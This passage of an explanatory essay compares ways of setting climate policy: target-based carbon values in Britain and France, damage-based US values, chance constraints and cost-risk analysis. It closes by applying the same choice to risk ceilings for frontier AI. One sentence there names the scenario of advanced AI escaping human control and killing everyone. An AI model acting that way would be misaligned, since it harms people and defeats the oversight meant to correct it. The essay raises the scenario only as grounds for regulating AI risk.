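In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested this prediction with groups of volunteers playing for real money. When the players knew the threshold, most groups contributed enough to stay on the safe side. Uncertainty about how much a catastrophe would cost made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the players were unsure where the threshold was. They could still agree on a collective goal, but they didn't contribute enough to meet it.

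In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow, but almost always failed when it was wide. Better early warning of a tipping point could therefore help cooperation, but only if it narrowed the range enough.

The experiments used small groups playing for modest sums, and governments can use trade measures, treaties and public pressure that the players didn't have. Still, the results are evidence against the view that a clear official target can substitute for a known threshold for catastrophe. Declaring a limit of 2°C gives governments a common goal, but it doesn't make catastrophe start at 2.01°C, and a government that knows this has the same reason to cheat as before.

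### Maximizing welfare inside the boundaries

Michael Sureth, Matthias Kalkuhl, Ottmar Edenhofer and Rockström himself have proposed a way to combine the two methods. PIK's *A new approach to assessing policies in the climate crisis* (2023) describes a planner who seeks the greatest welfare, as in cost-benefit analysis, but considers only policies that stay inside the planetary boundaries. The planner still counts the damages that economists can measure, while the boundaries cover the harms they cannot. A boundary can mark either a specific tipping point or the lower edge of a danger zone. Where scientists cannot measure a system's state directly, as with ecosystem health, the boundary can apply to a substitute such as tree cover.

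This fixes the fault in cost-effectiveness analysis that appeared when damages tripled in the one-variable example. With tripled damages, Sureth and colleagues' planner would stop at 1.67°C, where losses are smallest, instead of letting warming reach the 2°C limit. With the original damages, the planner would stop at 2°C. In this simple setting, the planner chooses the lower of the limit and the temperature that minimizes losses.

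Edenhofer sees an advantage in climate policy then appearing as an economic trade-off rather than a demand of natural science. But the trade-off applies only below the boundary, and someone has to decide where the boundary lies and how much risk justifies putting it there. Adding a boundary can also count the same harm twice if the damage function already includes an allowance for tipping, as the one in DICE-2023 does.

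The approach is hardest to apply to boundaries the world has already crossed. If the climate boundary is 350 parts per million, no policy available today satisfies it, so the planner has nothing to choose from. The method would then need another rule for how quickly to return to the boundary and how much the return may cost.

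## British carbon values: the price hidden in a limit

A government that has adopted a limit on emissions still needs to know how much it is worth paying to avoid a tonne. Britain publishes that figure as an official carbon value. When a ministry proposes a road or a boiler subsidy, its economists multiply the change in emissions by the carbon value and enter the result as a cost or a benefit. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives two examples. New rules for the heating market were credited with £153 million in carbon savings, while a discount on poorer households' energy bills added £70 million in carbon costs.

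Until 2009 the British government based its carbon value on an estimate of the damage caused by emissions. Since then it has calculated the value from the cost of meeting Britain's climate targets.

### Why Britain gave up on damages

*The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon* (Price, Thornton and Nelson, 2007) set out the last damage-based method. Officials called the result a "shadow price", but it came from the Stern Review's social cost of carbon. It started at £25.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2007 and rose by 2 percent a year.

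In the Stern Review's model, the harm from an extra tonne depends on how much greenhouse gas is already in the air, so officials had to choose a future path for greenhouse gas levels before they could calculate a price. They chose one that levels off at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. On a lower path, each extra tonne would do less harm and the price would be lower. This made the method awkward, because a government that aimed for a cooler world would have used a lower carbon price and so done less to achieve its aim.

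In *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), Britain's former Department of Energy and Climate Change announced the switch away from a carbon price based on damages. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon, or about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They left out knock-on effects such as mass migration, and there was little evidence for how damages rise with warming. Britain had also just passed a law requiring an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050, with a binding "carbon budget" for each five-year period until then. Nobody could show that a price based on damages would deliver those cuts. The economist Paul Watkiss agreed in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation* (2009), arguing that because the government had not derived its targets from damages, a damage-based price would likely cut emissions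 too little or too much to match them.

DECC accepted that in theory the choice of method makes no difference, since abatement cost and damage per tonne are equal at the optimum. In practice the two figures differ because nobody knows where the optimum is, and because countries negotiate how to divide emissions cuts. DECC also kept a role for damage estimates in setting the targets.

### How officials compute the value

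The basic method is to rank the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive, then add them up in that order until they meet the target. The carbon value is the cost per tonne of the last measure needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has to avoid 30 million tonnes a year. Insulation can avoid 10 million at £20 a tonne, wind farms 15 million at £60 and heat pumps another 10 million at £150. The country needs some of the heat pumps, so its carbon value is £150. If it tightens the target to 40 million tonnes and the next measure costs £300 a tonne, the carbon value doubles, even though a tonne of emissions does no more harm than before.

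The table compares the central values from 2009 with those from the 2021 revision, each in the prices of its time. In both sets, the range extends 50 percent above and below the central value, except for the 2009 price for traded emissions in 2020.

| Year of emission | Value set in 2009 | Value set in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £25 traded, £60 other | £241 |
| 2030 | £70 | £280 |
| 2050 | £200 | £378 |

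The 2009 series has two values for 2020 because Britain had two limits. Power stations and heavy industry traded permits under a European cap, so their emissions were valued at the expected permit price of £25 a tonne. Cars, homes and farms had a separate target that was harder to meet, so their emissions were valued at £60 a tonne. A tonne from a boiler does the same harm as a tonne from a power station, so a price based on damage would have had to be the same for both.

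By 2021 the government had signed the Paris Agreement and raised its 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) describes how officials recalculated the values. They took the median 2040 carbon price, £326, from the IPCC's scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with only a small temporary overshoot. They then calculated the values for other years forwards and backwards from 2040, assuming growth of 1.5 percent a year.

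The growth rate affects the carbon value about as much as the temperature limit does. In the same scenarios, the median price for 2030 was £163, compared with the official £280. The models' price doubles between 2030 and 2040, growing about 7 percent a year. If officials had extended that rate back to 2020, their value for that year would have been about £80 instead of £241. They justified slower growth on the grounds that Britain plans to cut emissions earlier than the world as a whole, but they called their 1.5 percent rate "indicative". The choice of model also matters, since the department's own model gave £576 for 2040.

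Later figures are the same series in newer prices. The Regulatory Policy Committee gives £273 for 2025, in 2022 prices. The *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* from the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent advisers, gives £281 in 2023 prices, rising to £409 in 2050. The department plans to review the method every five years.

### France and the United States

France also derives its carbon value from a target. France Stratégie's *La valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2019) raised the value for 2030 to €250 a tonne, from the €100 that an earlier commission chose in 2008. It attributed the increase to the new goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, changes in technology, and France's delay in cutting emissions. Delay raises a target-based price because a country then has to make up the missed cuts with more expensive measures. France Stratégie (2025) then raised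 the value for 2025 from €187 to €256, in 2023 euros, after the government proposed a tighter target for 2030.

The French value grows at 3.2 percent a year until 2060 and will reach about €560 in 2050. Because 3.2 percent is also the discount rate for public projects, avoiding a tonne in 2050 is worth as much today as avoiding one now, which is the usual condition for meeting a limit on total emissions at the lowest cost. The British value grows more slowly than the discount rate, so early cuts are worth more today than later ones. At the 3.5 percent rate in force in 2021, avoiding a tonne in 2050 was worth £160 in 2025, compared with £260 for a tonne avoided in 2025.

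The United States based its carbon values on estimated damages. Federal agencies used a social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, and in 2022 the usual official figure was $51 a tonne. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated $185 in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, with a 90 percent range from $44 to $413. About three quarters of the increase over the $44 in DICE-2016 came from lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar figure, $190, in 2023.

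On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order that withdrew the government-wide estimates of the social cost of carbon and disbanded the group that produced them. In May the White House told agencies to leave such estimates out of their analyses unless a law plainly required them. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 Endangerment Finding, the legal basis for federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act. Manski points out that the finding was a yes-or-no judgement that greenhouse gases endanger people, and gave no guidance on how to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. Agencies had used the social cost of carbon to do that.

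The federal government now has neither, but its agencies still value carbon, because any decision that affects emissions assigns them an implicit value, as DECC observed in 2009. If an agency leaves the damage out of its calculation, it values a tonne of emissions at zero.

### From a limit to a price and back

The one-variable example, in which the best temperature was 2.6°C, shows how to get from a limit to a price. Suppose the government sets the limit at 2°C. At that point the cost of abatement is rising by 1.82 × (3.6 − 2) = 2.91 percent of output for each further degree avoided. Damage is changing by 0.70 × 2 = 1.40 percent of output per degree. If the government loosened the limit slightly, it would save at the first rate and lose at the second, so the shadow price is the difference:

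shadow price = 2.91 − 1.40 = 1.51 percent of output per degree

Loosening the limit by a tenth of a degree confirms this. Abatement costs fall by 0.28 percent of output and damages rise by 0.14 percent of output, for a net gain of 0.14 percent. This is slightly less than a tenth of 1.51 because the gain shrinks as the limit loosens.

A government that picks 2°C acts as if damages were a little more than double its own estimate, as the example showed earlier. The factor is the ratio of the two rates, 2.91 / 1.40 = 2.1, and the same division works for any limit:

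| Limit | Cost of avoiding one more degree | Damage from one more degree | Shadow price | Damages implied by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 3.82% | 1.05% | 2.77% | 3.6 times the estimate |
| 2.0°C | 2.91% | 1.40% | 1.51% | 2.1 times the estimate |
| 2.6°C | 1.82% | 1.82% | 0 | equal to the estimate |

A charge can also produce the same result as a limit. If the government set no limit but charged 2.91 percent of output per degree of warming, people would cut emissions until the next cut cost more than the charge, which would hold warming to 2°C. A charge of 1.09 percent would hold it only to 3°C. Economists call this relationship duality, meaning that every binding limit implies a valuation of harm and vice versa.

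The British carbon value corresponds to the 2.91 in the example, which is the whole cost of the last step, not to the 1.51. It already includes both the damage and the extra weight that the limit adds, so an official who added a damage estimate to it would count the same harm twice.

### The price of 2°C in DICE

Using DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus report a 2020 social cost of carbon of $50 a tonne at the cost-benefit optimum and $75 with a 2°C limit. Under the limit, an extra tonne does its ordinary damage and also forces someone to cut a tonne elsewhere. The ordinary damage is below $50 because the world is cooler than at the optimum. The limit therefore accounts for at least a third of the $75.

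By 2050 the figures are $125 and $213, and their ratio has risen from 1.5 to 1.7, so no single multiple of the damage function would reproduce the 2°C path exactly. The carbon price needed to meet the limit in 2050 is $200, compared with $115 at the optimum and $63 under the extended Paris pledges. For the 1.5°C limit, which DICE cannot meet, the model gives a social cost of $3,557 in 2020 and $16,552 in 2050. Those figures reflect a collapse in output and should not be used to decide what a government should pay.

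A study of aviation shows what happens without the added weight of a limit. Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2025), in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, wanted to know when an aircraft should burn extra fuel to avoid making contrails, the ice clouds behind planes that also trap heat. They needed a price for the extra carbon dioxide, so they fixed three temperature paths in advance and calculated the damage from one more tonne along each. With Howard and Sterner's damages and a discount rate of about 2.4 percent, the results were:

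| Temperature path | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Peak of 1.8°C, then 1.5°C by 2100 | $400 |
| 2°C | $510 |
| 3°C | $710 |

Johansson and colleagues' price falls as the path gets stricter, whereas in DICE the 2°C limit raises the price. Both results are correct, because Johansson and colleagues count only damage, which is lower in a cooler world, while the DICE figure includes the cost of keeping to the limit. Their price is suitable for comparing two kinds of warming, but applying it would not necessarily keep the world on the path used to calculate it. The British shadow price of 2007 had the same weakness.

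### Where the translation fails

Duality holds exactly only when the planner knows the costs. Otherwise, a limit leaves the cost uncertain and a charge leaves the warming uncertain, even if the two were equivalent at the expected costs. Suppose abatement in the example turns out to be 50 percent more expensive than expected. Under a 2°C limit, the temperature stays the same, but the cost of the last degree rises from 2.91 to 4.37 percent of output. Under a fixed charge of 2.91 percent, that cost stays the same, but warming reaches 2.5°C.

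In 1974 Martin Weitzman compared the harm from setting a charge wrongly with the harm from setting a limit wrongly, assuming the planner sets each at the level that looks best beforehand. He showed that the charge does less harm when the cost of each further cut rises faster than the damage from each further degree, and that the limit does less harm when the damage rises faster, as it might close to a known tipping point.

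Converting a limit into a price can also fail when costs don't rise steadily. Suppose the first half of a country's emissions costs $120 a tonne to eliminate, because it has to build a new electricity grid, and the second half then costs $60. A government can order a cut of half, but no carbon price will produce one, because below $90 a tonne, the average cost, starting the cuts isn't worth the money, and above $90 eliminating all emissions is cheaper than paying the carbon price.

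A jump in damages at 2°C causes a similar problem. The limit alone doesn't show whether the planner fears an extra loss of 0.5% of output, which was enough in the one-variable example, or 50%.

A government may also refuse to trade off costs against damages. If clean technology became half as expensive, the cost of the last degree at a 2°C limit would fall to 1.46 percent of output, and the implied damages would fall from 2.1 times the estimate to almost exactly the estimate. The government would seem to expect half as much harm as before, although it had not changed its mind. If it adopted 2°C to protect island states or to keep a promise, the implied price measures only what the commitment costs.

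### Which price should governments use?

Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor, the critics of integrated assessment models cited earlier, favour deriving carbon prices from a target. In 2020 Noah Kaufman and colleagues proposed a version for the United States that starts from a date for reaching net zero and estimates only the prices needed in the near term. This avoids guessing the damage from warming or the cost of technology decades from now. British officials instead took 2040 as their starting point because they feared that an earlier year would understate the cost of later cuts.

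Joseph Aldy and colleagues defended the social cost of carbon in *Science* in 2021. They argued that a regulator has to compare the cost of a rule with the harm it prevents, and that a price derived from a target cannot measure that harm. Two of Britain's reviewers had raised the issue in 2009. Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, wrote that without the social cost of carbon an appraisal is closer to a financial analysis than an economic one. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, thought that a target-based price is correct for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but that policymakers who care about efficiency also need to know the damage emissions cause.

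Helm's distinction seems right, and the Climate Change Committee's 2026 analysis shows how easy it is to overlook. The committee used the official carbon values to choose measures for its path to net zero, generally leaving out any that cost more per tonne than the official value. It then used the same values to estimate the path's benefits, which came to 3.3 times the costs. Measures chosen this way are bound to do well when the same values are used to measure their benefits, so the result shows that the path is a cheap way to reach the target, but not that the target is worth reaching.

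The committee also repeated the calculation with Canada's carbon values, which are based on damages and are lower. Benefits were at least 1.8 times costs in that test and all its others. This is much better evidence for the target, though it relies on the committee's estimate that the transition will cost about 0.2 percent of national output a year. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that the government's comparable figure is 1.2 percent. The government still expects a net gain of £865 billion by 2050, but that total includes £1,495 billion for avoided climate damage and would be negative without it, so the result depends on the carbon value.

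British officials prefer target-based values partly because they consider them more transparent. Anyone can rebuild the British series from one number and a growth rate. But that number comes from integrated assessment models, the same family of models that officials distrust for estimating damages, and the growth rate is a judgement. Rennert and colleagues' model is harder to reproduce, but it shows more clearly what harm a tonne of emissions does. Of their $185 per tonne, deaths from changes in temperature account for $90, farming for $84 and sea-level rise for only $2. A reader can see that the figure includes nothing for lost species and judge whether it is too low.

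Neither method has produced a stable price. Britain's value for 2030 quadrupled between 2009 and 2021, and inflation explains little of that. The American figure fell to between about $1 and $7 under the first Trump administration, which counted only damage inside the United States and used higher discount rates. It then rose to $51 and then $190 before the government abandoned it. The British and French values changed mainly because governments tightened their targets, while the American one changed largely because new administrations made different choices on matters that can look technical, namely the discount rate and whose losses to count.

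A target-based price is only as legitimate as the target. In Britain, Parliament sets the target on the committee's advice. The most recent, the seventh carbon budget, became law on 24 June 2026 (Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026)) and requires emissions in 2040 to be 87 percent below their 1990 level. The United States has no such law, so a target-based price there would rest on a president's pledge, which the next president could withdraw. This makes the case for basing the price on estimated damages stronger in the United States than in Britain, although a president can withdraw a damage estimate just as quickly, as happened in 2025.

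Britain's net-zero target could change too, since the Conservatives and Reform UK have both promised to abandon it. If a future Parliament replaced it with a weaker one, officials using the present method would have to lower the carbon value, and some measures that now pass the test would fail. Each tonne emitted would do no less harm, and it would do more if other countries also relaxed their limits.

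## Two degrees with what probability? Cost-risk analysis

Nobody knows exactly how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, yet carbon values based on a temperature limit assume that officials know which emissions will keep to it. *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis* (Avakumović 2025) uses a distribution in which a doubling of carbon dioxide has about a 95 percent probability of eventually causing between 1.4 and 7.6°C of warming. The same emissions could therefore lead to a mild climate or a disastrous one, so a temperature limit needs a stated probability of success, called a safety level.

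Climate negotiators around 2010 wanted a "likely" chance of staying below 2°C. Held explains that the IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent, so a policy can meet this standard and still have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C. Economists who study the limit commonly use 65 or 66 percent.

### A limit as a chance constraint

Economists call a limit of this kind a chance constraint. The planner looks for the cheapest emissions path that satisfies

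probability (peak warming ≤ 2°C) ≥ p

where p is the safety level. This is cost-effectiveness analysis with a probability added.

A small change to the one-variable example shows how it works. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the climate is mild and a 30 percent chance that it is sensitive. The planner chooses emissions that would cause x degrees of warming if the climate is mild and 1.5 times as much if it is sensitive. Abatement costs 0.91 × (3.6 − x)² percent of output, as before, and the planner leaves damages out.

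With a safety level of 65 percent, the planner only has to protect the mild planet. The planner chooses x = 2, which costs 2.33 percent of output, and accepts that a sensitive planet would warm by 3°C. With a safety level of 75 percent, the planner has to protect the sensitive planet too. That requires x = 1.33 and costs 4.68 percent of output, about twice as much for the same temperature limit.

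### When learning does harm

Scientists will probably know more about climate sensitivity in a few decades, and a sensible plan should allow for that. Chance constraints handle it badly. Suppose the planner in the example finds out which climate is real before choosing any emissions, and still has to keep the limit with a probability of 65 percent:

| | Mild climate (70%) | Sensitive climate (30%) | Average abatement cost |
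|---|---|---|---|
| Planner acts without knowing | 2°C, costs 2.33% | 3°C, costs 2.33% | 2.33% |
| Planner learns first | 2°C, costs 2.33% | 2°C, costs 4.68% | 3.03% |

If the planner learns that the climate is sensitive, the original policy has no chance of keeping warming within the limit, so the planner has to switch to the expensive one. Learning raises the average cost by 0.70 percent of output, and a planner who follows the constraint should be willing to pay up to that amount to remain ignorant.

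The information does help, since a sensitive planet now warms by 2°C instead of 3°C. But under the constraint, safety beyond 65 percent has no value, so the calculation includes the extra cost but not the benefit. Held credits Blau with discovering in 1974 that information can have a negative value under such constraints. In 2011 Schmidt and colleagues, including Held, showed that the problem affects climate targets.

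Learning can also make the limit impossible to keep. Suppose past emissions have already committed the planet to more than 2°C of warming if the climate is sensitive. Before learning whether it is, the planner can still satisfy the constraint, because the 70 percent chance of a mild climate is enough. If the planner then learns that the climate is sensitive, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the rule doesn't specify what to do next.

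One possible repair is to apply the 65 percent requirement to the average over everything the planner could learn. In the example, the mild climate alone is then enough to meet the requirement. The average cost falls to 1.63 percent of output, but a planner who learns that the climate is sensitive can stop cutting emissions altogether, and the planet warms by 5.4°C in the case where warming is most dangerous.

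Held reports an anonymous reviewer's argument that nobody should ask what information is worth in cost-effectiveness analysis, because the method leaves out the benefits of climate policy. That omission does cause the trouble, but governments have to decide how much to spend on climate research and whether to keep options open for later, so they need a method that can value information.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty

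Schmidt and colleagues proposed cost-risk analysis, which replaces the hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it. The modeller first chooses a risk function, R. In the usual version it is zero below the limit and rises in a straight line above it:

up to 2°C: R = 0

above 2°C: R = T − 2

The planner then maximizes expected welfare minus weighted risk:

welfare = expected discounted sum over time of (utility from consumption − β × R)

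The weight β (beta) sets how much welfare the planner would give up to avoid a degree of overshoot. To find it, the modeller assumes that nobody will learn anything new and picks the β for which the best policy keeps warming below 2°C with exactly the chosen probability. The modeller then holds β fixed to study questions that they cannot answer with a chance constraint, such as the value of information.

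In the example, the penalty can be measured as a percentage of output. Any weight between about 2.5 and 6.5 percent per degree leads an uninformed planner to choose x = 2, as the chance constraint did. (A range of weights works because there are only two possible climates; with a continuous distribution, the calibration normally gives a single value.) With a weight of 3 percent per degree, the uninformed planner pays 2.33 percent for abatement and faces a 30 percent chance of a 3 percent penalty, for an expected total of 3.23 percent. An informed planner keeps warming to 2°C in both climates, which costs 3.03 percent on average and avoids the penalty. Information is therefore worth 0.20 percent of output, compared with minus 0.70 percent before.

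The penalty also gives a planner who cannot stay below 2°C a reason to stay close to that limit, but only if the penalty keeps rising with further warming. Schmidt and colleagues originally penalized the probability of crossing the limit, so the penalty for crossing it was the same however large the overshoot. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Supplement to Operationalizing Climate Targets under Learning*, found that such a penalty can lead a planner to abandon climate policy after bad news.

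The example has the same flaw if crossing 2°C costs a flat 4 percent of output. An uninformed planner still chooses x = 2. A planner who learns that the climate is sensitive would have to spend 4.68 percent to stay below the limit, so paying the penalty is cheaper. Further warming adds nothing to the penalty, so the planner stops cutting emissions and the planet again warms by 5.4°C.

Neubersch and colleagues excluded this outcome by requiring that a planner who has to miss the limit should miss it by as little as possible. Held shows that each further degree of overshoot must then add at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Neubersch and colleagues use a linear penalty because it is the mildest that meets this condition.

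### What climate information is worth

Neubersch and colleagues were the first to apply cost-risk analysis in an integrated assessment model. Their model, MIND, describes a world economy that divides its investment between fossil and renewable energy. Its simple climate module comes from the work of Petschel-Held and colleagues on tolerable windows. Neubersch and colleagues gave climate sensitivity twenty equally likely values and calibrated the penalty so that warming stays below 2°C with 66 percent probability. In the model, if nobody learns anything new, emissions fall almost to zero around 2050.

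They then compared learning the true climate sensitivity in 2015 with learning it in 2075. Learning it earlier was worth as much as a permanent 0.66 percent rise in consumption. In Held's summary, perfect information could save a third of mitigation costs and reduce the total welfare loss from the climate problem by a quarter. Held (2015) puts the value of this information at hundreds of billions of euros a year under a 2°C policy. It would let people emit more without exceeding the limit if climate sensitivity is low, or find out that it is high while they can still act.

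Real research would be worth less than this, because no programme could have found the exact sensitivity in 2015. Neubersch and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take at least 90 years to determine it from temperature records alone. The value also halves if the discovery comes 5 to 15 years later, depending on the discount rate, so much of the gain they calculated for 2015 is no longer available.

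Not all of the gain is money saved. With a strict safety level, most of it comes from spending less on abatement if the climate turns out to be less sensitive to emissions. With a loose safety level, all of it comes from a smaller penalty, and abatement spending doesn't fall. "A third of mitigation costs" therefore indicates how large the gain is, but it doesn't mean that mitigation would cost a third less.

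### How much of the limit known damages explain

Cost-risk analysis leaves out measured climate damage, as if economists knew nothing about it. Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz have put some of it back, in a study described in University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026). In their version, warming reduces output through a damage function, and the planner also faces a reduced penalty for exceeding 2°C:

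welfare = expected discounted sum over time of (utility after damages − k × β × R)

When k is 1, the full penalty applies. When k is 0, the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Avakumović took the damages from a model of the world economy with 60 regions and 30 sectors. They cover lower crop yields, changes in mortality, and lost productivity among people who work in the heat. He first calibrated β without damages, for a 2°C limit with a safety level of 65 percent. He then added the damages and lowered k to 0.42, which brought the safety level back to 65 percent. The explicit damages replaced 58 percent of the penalty, so Avakumović concludes that they account for the same share of the risk that the limit represents.

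That percentage is easy to misread. Avakumović also derived the quadratic damage function that would justify the limit without a penalty, and tried another function based on Howard and Sterner's review. The losses below follow from his formulas.

| Damage function | Loss at 2°C | Loss at 3°C | Penalty still needed for 65 percent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, mortality and work in the heat | 3.7% | 7.9% | 42 percent of the original |
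| Calibrated to justify the limit | 3.6% | 8.1% | none |
| Based on Howard and Sterner | 4.0% | 9.0% | none, and the limit could be stricter |

The damages in the top two rows are nearly the same, yet one needs 42 percent of the penalty and the other needs none. The planner's choice depends on how fast losses rise, and between 2 and 3°C the three measured kinds of damage rise only 5 to 8 percent more slowly than the calibrated function. Emissions also respond unevenly to the weight k. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 raises total emissions by just over 100 billion tonnes of carbon, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0 adds more than 200 billion. The 58 percent therefore measures how far the penalty can shrink, not how much of the harm from warming economists have counted.

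The bottom row also depends on which version of Howard and Sterner's estimate one uses. Hänsel and colleagues took a loss of 6.7 percent at 3°C from the same review. That is below the 8.1 percent needed here, so in this model a loss of that size would not justify the limit without some penalty.

The remaining 42 percent could represent harm that the damage function omits. Avakumović lists storm surges, other extreme events and a weaker Atlantic circulation among the missing effects. It could also represent other concerns, such as a commitment to island states or an aversion to climate risk. Part of it may exist only because 2°C is a round number. The method calculates the remainder by subtraction, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

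Avakumović suggests that the limit may be too lax, since three kinds of damage alone explain so much of it. This is plausible, but the explained share, like any valuation inferred from a limit, also depends on abatement costs. It would rise if clean energy became cheaper.

### Cost-benefit analysis with an invented damage function?

The penalty in cost-risk analysis looks like a damage function. In the example, the planner would behave the same way if each degree above 2°C destroyed 3 percent of output. Held rejects the comparison, arguing that the risk function expresses caution about harms that people know only in fragments, rather than an estimate of them. Neubersch and colleagues accept that cost-risk and cost-benefit analysis are formally similar, but point out that they work in opposite directions, since cost-risk analysis starts with the temperature and derives the penalty that would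 lead to it.

The suspicion about the mathematics is correct, and so is Held's interpretation of the numbers. Cost-risk analysis therefore cannot show that 2°C is the right limit, because the limit is one of its inputs. Someone who thinks 3°C would be acceptable has no reason to believe its estimate of the value of information. The method is useful to people who have already accepted a limit and want to plan consistently for what they may learn.

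Held proves that if nobody expects to learn, the shape of the penalty makes no difference to the best policy. The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that warming depends only on total emissions and that the important decisions come well before temperature peaks. Calibration then fixes the same total for the world's emissions whatever the shape of the penalty, and the planner spreads those emissions over time at the lowest cost, so the resulting policy is the same as under a chance constraint.

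Model results largely support this. In the 2014 version of MIND, the two methods agreed until about 2050. They then diverged because the modelled planet could cool once emissions fell, and a planner with a chance constraint responded by burning more fossil fuel. When Avakumović installed a newer climate module, in which temperature mostly stays at the level set by cumulative emissions, the two emissions paths never differed by more than 1.3 percent. This is reassuring about the roughly one thousand scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report, most of which modellers had calculated by cost-effectiveness analysis.

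The shape can matter more at extreme temperatures. If very high climate sensitivities are likely enough, the expected penalty for another tonne of emissions becomes infinite, much as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Calibrating to a 66 percent safety level is then possible only by pushing β towards zero. If scientists later ruled out the extreme values, the planner would face almost no penalty and would stop cutting emissions.

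Held's preferred solution is to stop increasing the penalty above 5°C of warming. He chose that figure because people survived an ice age about 5°C colder than the present but have never experienced a world that much hotter. With this cap, ruling out the extremes hardly changed the result in his test. The warming that the planner had a two-thirds chance of staying below went from 2°C to 1.95°C. But a planner with this penalty does not care whether the planet warms by 5 or 8°C, which is strange for a method meant to express precaution.

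The safety level is harder to defend. It comes from the IPCC's definition of "likely", and no government has explained why a one in three chance of failure is acceptable when one in two or one in ten is not. Yet it affects policy as much as the temperature does. In the model that Neubersch and colleagues used, a 66 percent chance of staying below 2.5°C required the same policy as a 42 percent chance of staying below 2°C. A politician could therefore keep the 2°C target but lower the required probability from 66 to 42 percent, which would have the same effect as raising the target to 2.5°C.

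The date when β is calibrated is also a choice, and it matters when governments delay mitigation. Delay makes an ordinary limit more expensive to meet, but Held cites an analysis in which, with β fixed, delay lowered mitigation costs because the planner accepted a lower chance of staying below 2°C. Climate risk rose three- to fourfold if action was delayed until 2050. A government could instead recalibrate β to restore the original safety level and pay more, but the mathematics does not determine whether it should.

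Repeated adjustment can undo a target. *Moving targets* (2015) models a succession of regulators. In 2000, their best policy is to stabilize carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million. But each regulator postpones most of the cuts, believing that later ones will carry out the plan, and the concentration peaks at 570.

### When nobody can defend the odds

Safety levels and cost-risk analysis both need probabilities for climate sensitivity, and Manski doubts that anyone can supply credible ones. Climate scientists often average the forecasts of many models with equal weights, a practice known as "model democracy". Manski finds no compelling basis for equal weights, and he quotes an IPCC report acknowledging that no universal, robust method of weighting exists.

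In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed keeping the models separate and choosing a policy by minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. In 2022 they applied the same rule to the discount rate, allowing any value in the range economists have used. A planner can then choose a policy without first settling the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

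In the example with a mild and a sensitive climate and a penalty of 3 percent of output per degree above 2°C, minimax regret gives x = 1.85. A mild planet warms by 1.85°C and a sensitive one by 2.78°C, and in either case the planner's total loss is 0.44 percent of output more than if the planner had known the climate in advance. A planner who trusted the 70 percent probability of a mild climate would choose x = 2. Minimax regret is stricter here because it doesn't account for the sensitive climate being less likely.

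For the same reason, the result depends on which climates are on the list. If the planner adds one in which the planet warms twice as much as in the mild case, the choice falls to x = 1.64, however unlikely that climate is. Someone still has to decide which models are credible enough to include. Minimax regret removes the need for probabilities but not for value judgments, because the planner still needs the 3 percent penalty, or some damage function, to compare the harm from warming with the cost of avoiding it. It also has no place for a safety level, since a planner without probabilities can't apply a target such as "2°C with a probability of 66 percent".

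*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to several parts of a climate-economy model at once and finds that emissions should fall faster. Its range of damage functions is much wider than its range of abatement costs, because few alternative cost functions were available in a usable form. This may bias the result towards fast cuts, since the calculation includes more ways to regret doing too little than spending too much. The study also leaves out learning, which cost-risk analysis was designed to handle.

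## A ceiling on catastrophic AI risk, by decree or by optimization

Governments and companies face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI could speed up science and make people much richer. It could also help terrorists make biological weapons, or escape human control and kill everyone. Some researchers want to fix the largest acceptable risk of catastrophe in advance, as governments did when they set a 2°C limit on warming. Some economists instead calculate how much risk the benefits would justify.

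### Limits on capabilities instead of probabilities

A risk ceiling is a stated maximum probability of catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how one could work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. For example, a rule might forbid a company to release a model that raises the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

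Other industries have such limits. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries also have a middle zone between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This rule resembles Bishop's exception for unacceptable costs, but it never permits a risk above the upper limit.

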